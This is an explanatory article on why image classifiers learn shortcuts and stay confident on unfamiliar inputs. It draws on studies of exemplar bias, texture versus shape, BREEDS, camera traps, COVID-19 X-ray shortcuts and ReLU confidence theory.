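Exemplar bias is the accuracy after zero-shot training minus the accuracy after partial exposure. A difference of zero indicates a rule-based learner. Dasgupta and colleagues write that people typically give the rule-based answer after partial exposure.

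They tried the method on a small language network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The presence of the word "film" took the place of flight. It occurs in about half of the reviews and favours neither kind, but the researchers chose the training reviews to create the three conditions. They then tested the network on the missing combination of word and opinion:

| Training condition | Accuracy on the missing combination |
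|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |

The first row shows that the network strongly preferred to classify by the word rather than the opinion. The other two rows show that extra training data made the network much worse. After training only on reviews without "film", it did well on reviews that contained the word. When the training set also included reviews with "film", all expressing the same opinion, the network used the word as evidence of that opinion, although it could have classified the added reviews correctly without it.

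Part of this drop could come from the network's preference for the word. To separate the two effects, Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on photographs of celebrities, using six pairs of attributes such as hair colour and sex. Exemplar bias was larger where the networks preferred the misleading attribute, but it was still present for pairs where they had no preference.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise men using data that contained no blond men. It classified about 60% of blond men correctly. When the researchers also removed every photograph of a blond woman from the training data, the figure rose to about 75%. Adding varied examples can therefore reduce accuracy if they cover only some of the missing combinations. Other training mixtures with the same overall correlation between gender and hair colour did not produce this drop, so a developer who measures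 only the correlation could miss the problem.

These networks used a feature they didn't need, while Shah and colleagues' networks ignored features that would have helped. The difference may arise because a network uses one feature exclusively when it is far simpler than the others, but combines features that are about equally simple.

### The dispute over texture and shape

The best-known claim about image networks is that they prefer texture to shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence. It had labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence.

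In one study, people and four networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, using 16 kinds of object. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17% to 43%.

A network can do fairly well on ImageNet by relying on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's outline. Its top five labels included the right one for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. When they trained and tested the network on these pictures, its top-five accuracy was only 10%.

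A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape in 81% of its matching answers on the conflict test, up from 22%. The network's design was the same, so the preference depended heavily on the training data. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both sets of pictures, with a final round on the ordinary ones, brought it back to 76.7%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute both the test and its conclusion. In the conflict pictures, the borrowed texture includes colour and pieces of outline. It also covers the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

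Burgert and colleagues used a removal test instead, with 800 photographs of 16 kinds of object. To remove the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges, and conversion to grey removed colour. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that people and two versions of ResNet-50 kept:

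| | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture. They acknowledge that no filter removes one feature cleanly, and that shuffling adds artificial block edges that could themselves cause errors.

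*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection. If shuffling destroys more of the information that separates the categories than smoothing does, accuracy will fall further under shuffling whatever the network relies on. Jiang and colleagues estimated this damage with a fixed set of image measurements that did not come from the networks under test. They then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five CNNs in the study lost more accuracy from blurring, which they take as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

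Matching the damage may not fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping. Four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping in a pilot comparison at fixed settings, before they matched the damage. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under warping. Blurring also weakens edges, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may be a loss of local shape. Burgert and colleagues measured a shape score of 0.66 after this kind of blurring and 0.80 after the filter in their main experiment, on a scale where an untouched picture scores 1.

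The conflict test has drawn further criticism. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that networks and people had trouble recognising many of the original conflict pictures. When networks could choose from all their labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of cases on average and the texture in 21%. The usual score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how low these rates are. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

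Repainting the training pictures may have less effect than it first appeared to. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), erasing the borrowed texture from the background of the test pictures raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. In an analysis of which pixels mattered, a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures still based its decisions on small, texture-rich patches rather than the whole object.

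As Jiang and colleagues note, the conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when two cues conflict, while the removal test measures how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. A network can therefore follow texture in a conflict picture and still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs. The evidence still supports a difference between people and ordinary ImageNet networks on conflict pictures, though the size of the difference depends on how researchers make and score the pictures. The evidence also suggests that these networks depend more on small details than on the whole outline. Researchers still disagree about whether the important details are edges or surface patterns.

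The conflict test is closer to the bat's situation, since a bat combines cues that usually belong to different classes. It has the fur of a mammal, but its wings make its shape somewhat like a bird's. A network that prefers texture, and so classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, might classify a bat correctly if the fur is visible.

### Whether the bias can be changed

Developers can change some of these preferences without changing the network's design. For instance, modern training made ResNet-50 much less dependent on local shape. Shah and colleagues found simplicity bias harder to change. It persisted across several training procedures and under two common constraints on training, penalising large weights and switching off random units.

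An activation function is the nonlinear step that a network applies to the values in each layer. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes evidence that the choice of this function can strengthen or weaken the simplicity bias, and argues that the bias is not always desirable. For example, the bias makes sharp edges hard to reproduce for a network that stores an image as a mathematical function. But many researchers think the same bias keeps large networks from fitting noise in their training data, so weakening it could make a classifier worse on familiar inputs.

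*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists activation functions, restrictions on the weights and altered training pictures as ways to adjust the bias, but notes that researchers had not yet examined these methods thoroughly on large models. Developers have no general setting that makes a network choose feathers over flight. Weakening the bias towards simple features also doesn't specify which of the more complex ones the network should use.

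### How people weigh kind against looks

Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, gave people a problem with a similar structure. They used sets of three pictures in which the third looked like one of the first two but belonged to the same kind as the other. In one set, adults saw a flamingo and a bat, and read in the captions that the flamingo's heart had only a right aortic arch and the bat's only a left one. They then saw a blackbird, which looked more like the bat but was labeled a bird, with a question about its heart in the caption.

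Twenty university students each judged 20 such sets and based 86% of their choices on kind rather than appearance. Another group of students confirmed that appearance and kind conflicted in the pictures. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the lookalikes 5.49 for similarity on average and the pairs of the same kind 2.46.

Four-year-olds heard simpler facts. For example, an experimenter told them that a tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that a dolphin comes up to breathe, then asked about a shark, which she called a fish. The children answered by kind rather than looks 68% of the time. In a repeat of the study, the experimenter explained that there were two good answers and asked for the better one, and the children answered by kind 73% of the time. Children who heard no facts about the other two pictures were right 53% of the time, which is close to chance, so the others were not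 just relying on what they already knew. When name and looks agreed, children were right 88% of the time, so looks still influenced them when the two conflicted.

In all of these studies, the experimenters supplied the names, so participants didn't have to work out from the picture that the blackbird was a bird. That is the step where the classifier fails on the bat. The results concern what people infer about an animal once they know its kind, and don't establish that people would recognise an unfamiliar animal more reliably than a network would.

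In 2004, the psychologists Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher proposed a different explanation of the children's choices. In their model, young children generalise by overall similarity rather than by reasoning about kinds. A shared name counts as one more similar feature, and it can outweigh a difference in looks. In the terms of Dasgupta and colleagues, such a child would be an exemplar-based learner who treats the word "fish" as a feature of the animal, much as a fin is.

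Gelman and Markman also found that children still followed the kind in 63% of their choices when the experimenter used different words for the two animals, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". This is weak evidence that children did not need to hear the same word twice, because they matched by kind 57% of the time even when they only had to choose a coloured dot for a picture, a task in which the kind is irrelevant.

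When the questions were about properties that depend on appearance, such as how much an animal weighs, children followed the kind in only 49% of their choices, even though the experimenter again gave the animals shared names. This is a stronger challenge to the idea that a shared name simply adds a fixed amount of similarity, since that should have affected answers about weight about as much as answers about breathing. However, of the 20 children who answered the appearance questions, four consistently followed looks, four consistently followed the name, and 12 showed no clear pattern.

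## The same error in photographs, wildlife surveys and hospital scans

The cause of the error is easy to find in the example with only two features. With a real network, researchers usually measure the error first and then look for the cause, which they sometimes don't find. They measure how much accuracy falls when the inputs change and, less often, the network's confidence in its wrong answers.

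### New members of a familiar class

BREEDS is the published test closest to the bat example. Santurkar and colleagues built it from ImageNet, which has a thousand narrow labels, such as "Siamese cat" and "king penguin". They grouped these labels into broad classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and corrected the grouping by hand where it made no visual sense. WordNet, for example, groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings". They then randomly assigned half the labels in each broad class to training and the other half to testing. Both halves come from the same collection of photographs, so a change of camera or photographer is unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy.

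One of the four tests, ENTITY-13, has 13 broad classes, including "bird" and "mammal". Each class has ten kinds in training and ten others in the test. The training mammals include tigers, Siamese cats and hippopotamuses, and the test mammals include llamas, armadillos and beagles. Neither set includes bats. Another test, LIVING-17, has 17 narrower classes, each with two kinds in training and two others in the test. Its training bears are sloth bears and American black bears, and its test bears are brown bears and polar bears.

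In ENTITY-13, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled 91.5% of new pictures of familiar kinds but only 62.5% of pictures of unseen kinds. In LIVING-17 its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 58.2%, and in a similar test with man-made objects it fell from 88.1% to 41.8%. These figures come from random splits, and accuracy fell further when the researchers chose test kinds far from the training kinds in the hierarchy.

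Santurkar and colleagues also checked that people could recognise the unseen kinds. They showed people 20 pictures from each of two classes and asked them to sort 12 new pictures into those classes. They hid the class names so that people would have to rely on the pictures. People did nearly as well on unseen kinds as on familiar ones. On the same two-way choice, the best network beat them on familiar kinds but did worse on unseen ones. But most people already know what a polar bear is, so the comparison doesn't show that they learned more from the training pictures than the network did.

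These results don't show which features caused the errors. Both kinds of bear in the training set are dark, so the networks may have relied on dark fur, which polar bears lack, but this is only a guess. The evidence about which part of the network was at fault is better. Retraining only the last layer of the LIVING-17 network on pictures of the unseen kinds raised its accuracy on those kinds from 58.2% to 86.0%. The network therefore already computed most of the features it needed but weighted them badly, as the two-feature classifier does with the bat's coat.

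Relying too much on texture doesn't seem to be the main problem. Santurkar and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on pictures repainted like those of Geirhos and colleagues, so that texture no longer indicated the label. Its accuracy on the unseen kinds in LIVING-17 fell from 58.2% to 44.0%, which suggests that texture is useful for recognising these animals.

The size of the drop also depends on the learning method. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers that learn what pictures of each class look like as a whole, then choose the class that best accounts for a new picture. On LIVING-17 and a 30-class version of the test, these classifiers did better on unseen kinds than ordinary networks that were equally accurate on familiar kinds. The advantage was much larger in the 30-class version.

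### Confidence on unseen kinds

The original BREEDS results cover only accuracy. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, measured confidence in a very similar situation. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort animals into mammals, birds, fishes and herptiles (reptiles and amphibians), using half of the ImageNet kinds in each class, and tested it on the other half. A second network was trained to tell cats from dogs and tested on new breeds. A third was trained to tell men from women using faces of people aged 18 to 59, then tested on younger and older people.

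For each task, Li and Hoiem also looked only at the answers with a confidence of at least 99%. If a classifier is well calibrated, fewer than 1% of these should be wrong:

| Task | Error, familiar kinds | Error, unseen kinds | Error at 99% confidence, familiar | Error at 99% confidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal, bird, fish or herptile | 10.4% | 29.1% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Cat or dog | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
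| Man or woman | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.5% | 6.0% |

Even on unseen kinds, more than 90% of the very confident answers were right. Confident errors like the one about the bat are therefore unusual, but they are several times more common than the stated confidence implies.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured confidence on two of the BREEDS tests and on larger collections. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes with hundreds of kinds in training and thousands of unseen ones. In iNaturalist-25, the classes are 25 biological orders and the unseen kinds are species. The results for ResNet-50 were:

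| Test | Accuracy, familiar kinds | Accuracy, unseen kinds | Average confidence, familiar | Average confidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVING-17 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Man-made objects | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy in every test, and the same was true of the four other network designs that Su and colleagues tried. In LIVING-17, confidence in answers about unseen kinds averaged 84.4%, so the wrong answers must have averaged at least about 64%, even if every right answer had a confidence of 100%. A network that gave all 17 labels equal probability would have a confidence of about 6%.

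Confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In LIVING-17, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time for familiar kinds, but only 75% for unseen kinds. A system that answered only when its confidence was high would therefore give more wrong answers for unseen kinds.

Networks do lose confidence when a picture is visibly damaged. Su and colleagues applied standard forms of damage, such as blur and noise, to pictures of the familiar kinds of animal in LIVING-17. When the damage lowered accuracy as much as the unseen kinds did, confidence fell by an average of 19 points for the damaged pictures and 9 points for the unseen kinds. A clear photograph of an unfamiliar animal is therefore less likely to produce a warning than a poor photograph of a familiar one, even when the risk of error is the same.

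The averages combine classes with very different results. The ImageNet-25 network was trained on three kinds of big cat. Its accuracy was 96.0% on those kinds and 5.3% on unseen kinds, but its average confidence on the unseen kinds was still about 86%. For dogs, with 117 kinds in training, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%, and for birds, with 34 kinds, it fell from 97.7% to 91.3%.

Classes with many kinds might be easier to classify, so Su and colleagues also varied the number of kinds while keeping the number of training pictures per class fixed. Training on four kinds per class instead of one raised accuracy on unseen kinds from 26.1% to 45.8% and reduced overconfidence. This is a reason to collect more varied examples, although Dasgupta and colleagues found that added examples can hurt when they cover only some of the missing combinations of features.

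### Animals in unfamiliar places

A classifier can miss a familiar animal when its surroundings are new. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with photographs of cows labelled by Clarifai, a commercial service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or higher, but no animal. For a third picture, also by the water, it returned "mammal" at 0.96 but not "cow".

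Clarifai probably missed the cow on the beach because its training pictures usually showed cows on pasture. However, Beery and colleagues did not have those training pictures, and they presented the cows as an illustration rather than a test. The error also differs from the one about the bat because Clarifai can return several labels for one picture, so it could leave out the cow without giving a wrong label instead.

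Their main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or motion. The dataset had 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as bobcat and coyote. Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures taken at ten of the locations on even days. They tested it on pictures from the same locations on odd days and on pictures from nine other locations. Each camera's background hardly changes, and each location has its own mix of animals. The background could therefore help the network guess the animal in training, but at a new location it is either no help or misleading.

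The network mislabelled 19.1% of the pictures from known locations and 41.0% from new ones. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The cropped pictures still differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, and could include some background. So the background accounts for part of the errors at new locations, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the network's reliance on it.

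Beery and colleagues' results include some indirect evidence about confidence, although they did not report calibration. The cameras take up to five pictures in a row, and the researchers used the network's most confident answer for each sequence. This answer was wrong for 17.7% of sequences at known locations and 34.5% at new ones. The network labelled no picture correctly in 14.9% of sequences at known locations and 28.7% at new ones. The differences, 2.8% and 5.8%, are the sequences in which it labelled at least one picture correctly but was more confident in a wrong answer about another. Such cases were about twice as common at new locations.

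A larger training set does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) cite a 2020 study by Tabak and colleagues, who trained a network on more than three million camera-trap pictures from 18 projects across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% on pictures from those projects but as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. The 36% is the worst result, so it doesn't indicate how well the network would do at a typical new site.

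O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, of the University of Exeter, argue that such failures are unavoidable when developers use a test score to predict performance elsewhere. Those developers are assuming that the test pictures vary in the same ways as the pictures the model will be used on. In wildlife surveys, distance, angle, background and the other species present can all vary at once, so no test set covers every combination. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that developers can reliably test a model for a particular use only on data from that use.

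Their article bases its argument on other researchers' experiments and contains no new measurements of accuracy or confidence. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, Murray describes a possible result as "something that's not working well, but seems very confident in its conclusions". Measurements by Li and Hoiem and by Su and colleagues support this for kinds of animal a classifier wasn't trained on, but not directly for new camera locations.

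O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also write that standard scores can be unrelated to real error rates, and that better scores can even accompany higher error rates. In the BREEDS results, however, networks with higher accuracy on familiar kinds usually kept a larger share of that accuracy on unseen kinds, so the ordinary test still helped to rank them, although it greatly overstated how well they would do. BREEDS changes only the kind of animal, while a new survey site can change many things at once. Testing on local pictures would reveal many of these problems before a survey starts, but it would not help with a species that first appears after the test.

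### Hospital scans

In hospital data, a feature can correlate with the diagnosis because of how researchers assembled the dataset. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined which parts of an image influenced such networks' answers. It found that the networks relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed on X-rays from new hospitals.

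The cause was how researchers had gathered the training data. In the worst case, all the X-rays of people with COVID-19 come from one source and all the others from elsewhere. Any difference between the sources, such as the equipment or the markings that staff add to the images, then predicts the diagnosis. As Janizek explained in an article from the University of Washington, a system can "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology". Those differences stop predicting the diagnosis at a hospital where patients with and without COVID-19 are X-rayed on the same machine.

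Physics World reported that the team built one model representative of dozens of published ones, then trained hundreds of slightly different versions of it to account for the random variation that D'Amour and colleagues studied. A poor result from a single model might have been bad luck, but performance dropped on new datasets across the team's models. Physics World also mentioned arrows marked on the X-rays as one possible shortcut.

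Testing at another hospital is the usual protection against such errors, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it is not enough. If the second hospital marks its images the same way as the first, the shortcut still works there, so a high test score doesn't prove that the network uses signs of disease.

A more direct check is to look for shortcuts in the data before training the medical classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one non-medical property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier separates the COVID-19 X-rays from the others better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists put together. They found neither in three collections that medical professionals curated,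 two of which came from several institutions. Combining data from different hospitals therefore does not always create these shortcuts. The method detects only shortcuts that researchers think to test for, so a clean result does not rule out others.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to one type of network. Its examples of misleading features are the patient's position and text on the image. Position can predict illness because staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed. The paper also warns that adding data may not help, because new images from the same sources can repeat the same pattern. It presents tools that check and standardise large X-ray collections and select images for a person to review. These tools could make shortcuts easier to find, but they do not test whether a trained classifier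 relies on one.

### The tank detector and the snow detector

Writers often explain this kind of error with a story about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. In the story, the network did perfectly, but it had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, because all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones.

The story is probably a legend. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected many versions of it and found no original source. The versions contradict each other. In some, the network detects clouds, and in others it detects the angle of the shadows, the trees, or a difference in how the film was developed. Its task is to find hidden tanks in one version, to tell American tanks from Russian ones in another, and to tell real tanks from plywood copies in a third. In Yudkowsky's version,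 the network passes a test on photographs held back from training and fails only when the Pentagon tries it. In another, it fails the researchers' own test.

Gwern traces the story to a question about early tank-recognition research that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin was speculating about what might have gone wrong, but according to Gwern, the researchers had chosen their training pictures in a way that avoided the problem.

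In another well-known example, a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the picture. Many people don't realise that this bias was deliberate. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained the classifier on only 20 pictures, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

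The researchers deliberately chose training pictures that would produce a bad classifier, to test whether people would notice the fault. Participants first saw ten of its answers, including two errors, on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier, and fewer than half mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the researchers showed them which parts of the pictures had determined the answers, almost all of them identified the snow, and trust fell. The sample was small, but the experiment is reasonable evidence that people can miss a shortcut even when they have seen the errors it causes. It doesn't show how often classifiers learn such shortcuts from data that nobody has arranged. Gwern found a 2017 retelling that left out the deliberate choice of pictures and presented the result as an accident.

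The COVID-19 X-rays are better evidence that shortcuts arise by accident, because the people who assembled them were trying to build a useful medical dataset. In the stories, snow or weather explains every answer, but in Beery and colleagues' test, cropping out most of the background removed only some of the errors. Measured failures are usually partial. The BREEDS networks correctly labelled about 40% to 60% of the pictures of unseen kinds, far above chance, so a user who checked only a few could easily conclude that the classifier worked.

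## Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar inputs

A network tested on the unseen animals in LIVING-17 labelled 57% of the pictures correctly, but its average confidence was 84%. Three causes can keep confidence that high. Softmax compares the labels only with one another, so evidence against all of them has no effect. The network may never compute the features that would contradict its answer. In many networks, the scores passed to softmax can also grow as an input moves away from the training data.

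### Evidence against every label

If a classifier that labels pictures "bird" or "mammal" sees an aeroplane, and the wings favour "bird" while the metal and wheels lower both scores equally, it is as confident in "bird" as it would be from the wings alone. A real classifier is unlikely to have a feature that lowers both scores. For each training picture, the cross-entropy loss pushes the right label's score up by exactly as much as it pushes the other scores down in total. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) describes how this affects a network's last layer: if the starting weights are small and training penalises large ones, the weights that connect a feature to the different labels add up to almost zero. With two labels, a feature that counts against "bird" therefore counts about equally for "mammal".

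*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that withholding an answer when the highest probability was low made deep networks somewhat better at rejecting unknown objects, but did not solve the problem of images made to fool them.

A classifier's raw scores contain some information that is lost when softmax converts them to probabilities. Dietterich and Guyer tried to detect new classes using either the highest raw score or the highest softmax probability. The raw score did better on all five tests, but only by 0.005 to 0.033 in AUROC. Softmax therefore seems to explain only a small part of the failure to detect unfamiliar inputs, most of which is already present in the raw scores.

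### Features that training did not need

The bat's fur lowers the two-feature classifier's confidence only slightly, from the sparrow's 99.9% to 99.6%. Without the coat feature, the bat and the sparrow would be identical inputs and get the same confidence. The developer supplied that feature, but an image network has to learn to detect fur from pixels. If wings already separate the training birds from the training mammals, learning to detect fur would barely lower the loss. The networks that ignored whether a digit came with a car or a truck are an extreme case of this.

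Dietterich and Guyer propose that image networks respond to the absence of familiar features in a new object, not to the presence of new ones. They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of its last-layer features exceeded a fixed level for each image. Images from the six known classes activated about ten features on average, while images from the other four classes activated about six.

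In another experiment, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds, dogs and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. They blurred the object to see which features responded to it and not the background. In the unfamiliar picture whose highest class score was the lowest, features that normally respond to the predicted object were weak or missing, which lowered the score by 6.2 compared with a typical familiar picture. Features that normally signal that something is absent lowered it by 1.1, and the remaining object-related features lowered it by less than 0.2 in total.

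If this is right, a new object lowers the score mainly because it lacks features the network learned from known classes. A bat has wings, and its fur can't lower the score for "bird" if the network has no feature for fur. Dietterich and Guyer also tested whether a richer set of features helps detect new classes. They trained one network on ten classes and another on the same ten plus 80 others, then used only the scores for the original ten to detect new classes. Training on the extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

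Some confident errors have causes other than missing features. The LIVING-17 network, for example, already computed most of the features it needed but weighted them badly.

### Scores that grow with distance

Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% in almost every direction, if the input can move far enough. The proof has four steps:

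1. Each ReLU unit is either on, when its input is positive, or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum per label. The score of label k for an input x is then vₖ · x + aₖ, where vₖ is a set of weights and aₖ a constant. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so it divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions.
2. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray from the origin therefore can't leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
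3. In this last region, the input αx, which is x multiplied by α, has the score α(vₖ · x) + aₖ for label k. Let k* be the label with the largest vₖ · x. As α grows, its lead over every other label grows in proportion, and the constants matter less and less.
4. The confidence in k* is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(vₗ − vₖ\*) · x + aₗ − aₖ\*)), where the sum runs over all other labels l. Every exponent falls without limit, so the confidence tends to 1.

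A network with two ReLU units is enough to show this. Let the first unit be h₁ = max(0, flight − 2), the second h₂ = max(0, −coat), and the logit for "bird" h₁ − 2h₂. With the features from the earlier example, a sparrow at (3, 1) has the logit 1 and a cow at (−3, −1) has −2, so the network labels the training animals correctly. It also labels the bat correctly, since the bat's logit is −1. Multiplying the bat's features by α changes the answer:

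| α | Features | h₁ | h₂ | Logit | Probability of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 2 | (6, −2) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | (15, −5) | 13 | 5 | 3 | 95% |
| 10 | (30, −10) | 28 | 10 | 8 | 99.97% |

Once α exceeds 2/3, both units are on and the logit is α − 2, which grows without bound as α increases. So even a network that classifies the bat correctly will assign a probability near 1 to the wrong label for inputs far enough out in the same direction.

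The same network illustrates the theorem's conditions. The result covers "almost every" direction because the scores of two labels can grow at the same rate in some directions. In the direction (2, −1), the growth of the two units cancels, and the logit stays at −2 however far the input moves. The theorem also requires that no two labels have identical weights within a region. The region containing the penguin at (−3, 1) breaks this condition because both units are off there, so the probability stays at 50% at any distance. Hein and colleagues consider such regions very unlikely in a normally trained network. Their proof covers the usual kinds of layer in image networks if the activation function is ReLU or the closely related leaky ReLU.

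A radial basis function network becomes uncertain far from its training data. Each training example adds an amount to the scores that shrinks with distance, so far from all the examples, every score is close to zero and the labels get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues proved this result. Confidence far from the data therefore depends on the network's design as well as on softmax.

A classifier whose confidence fades with distance from the training data can still confidently mislabel a bat as a bird if the bat is much closer to the training birds than to the training mammals. Suppose each group of training animals adds a term to the logit that is positive for birds, negative for mammals, and shrinks with distance as exp(−γ · distance²). Suppose also that the classifier gives sparrows a 99.9% probability of being birds. If γ is 0.5, the bat's probability of being a bird is 72%.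 If γ is 0.1, the terms shrink more slowly with distance and the probability is 98.9%.

### How far the theorem applies to pictures

A flight value of 30 doesn't correspond to any animal. Pixel values also have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues state that, for this reason, their theorem does not apply directly to images.

Researchers multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Scaling pushed pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers then clipped them back to it. Each network still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the clipped images.

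Confidence on ordinary unfamiliar pictures was lower. The table gives the average confidence of the four networks on new pictures of the familiar kind, on pictures from other collections, and on smoothed random noise:

| Training pictures | Familiar kind | Other collections | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 49.2% to 82.1% | 46.3% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.2% to 73.2% | 72.0% |
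| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8% to 80.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1% to 59.2% | 61.4% |

The first three networks have ten labels and the last has a hundred, so giving every label equal probability would mean a confidence of 10% for the first three and 1% for the last. Every network was less confident on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, but still far more confident than it should have been. When the researchers altered the noise to raise confidence, average confidence reached 100% for all four networks. They also designed a training method to lower confidence on noise, but confidence still rose again once they multiplied the inputs by a large enough number.

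Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, estimated how much different causes matter in ordinary image tests. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. A detector based on the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.884. Another detector, which used the same last-layer features but measured an input's distance from the clusters of training images, reached 0.926.

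Pearce and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.042 mainly to high softmax confidence outside those groups. They attribute the remaining 0.074 to overlap, where an unfamiliar picture produces the same last-layer features as a training picture because the network never computed the features that distinguish them. By this estimate, overlap has a larger effect than growing scores do. The estimate assumes that the second detector describes the groups accurately, so any fault in that detector makes overlap look more important than it is.

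### Images built to fool a network

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) provided the best-known early evidence that networks can be extremely confident about meaningless images. The study used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps the versions that raise a network's confidence in some label. For a network trained on handwritten digits, 200 rounds produced images with a median confidence of 99.99%, although people could not recognise any digits in them.

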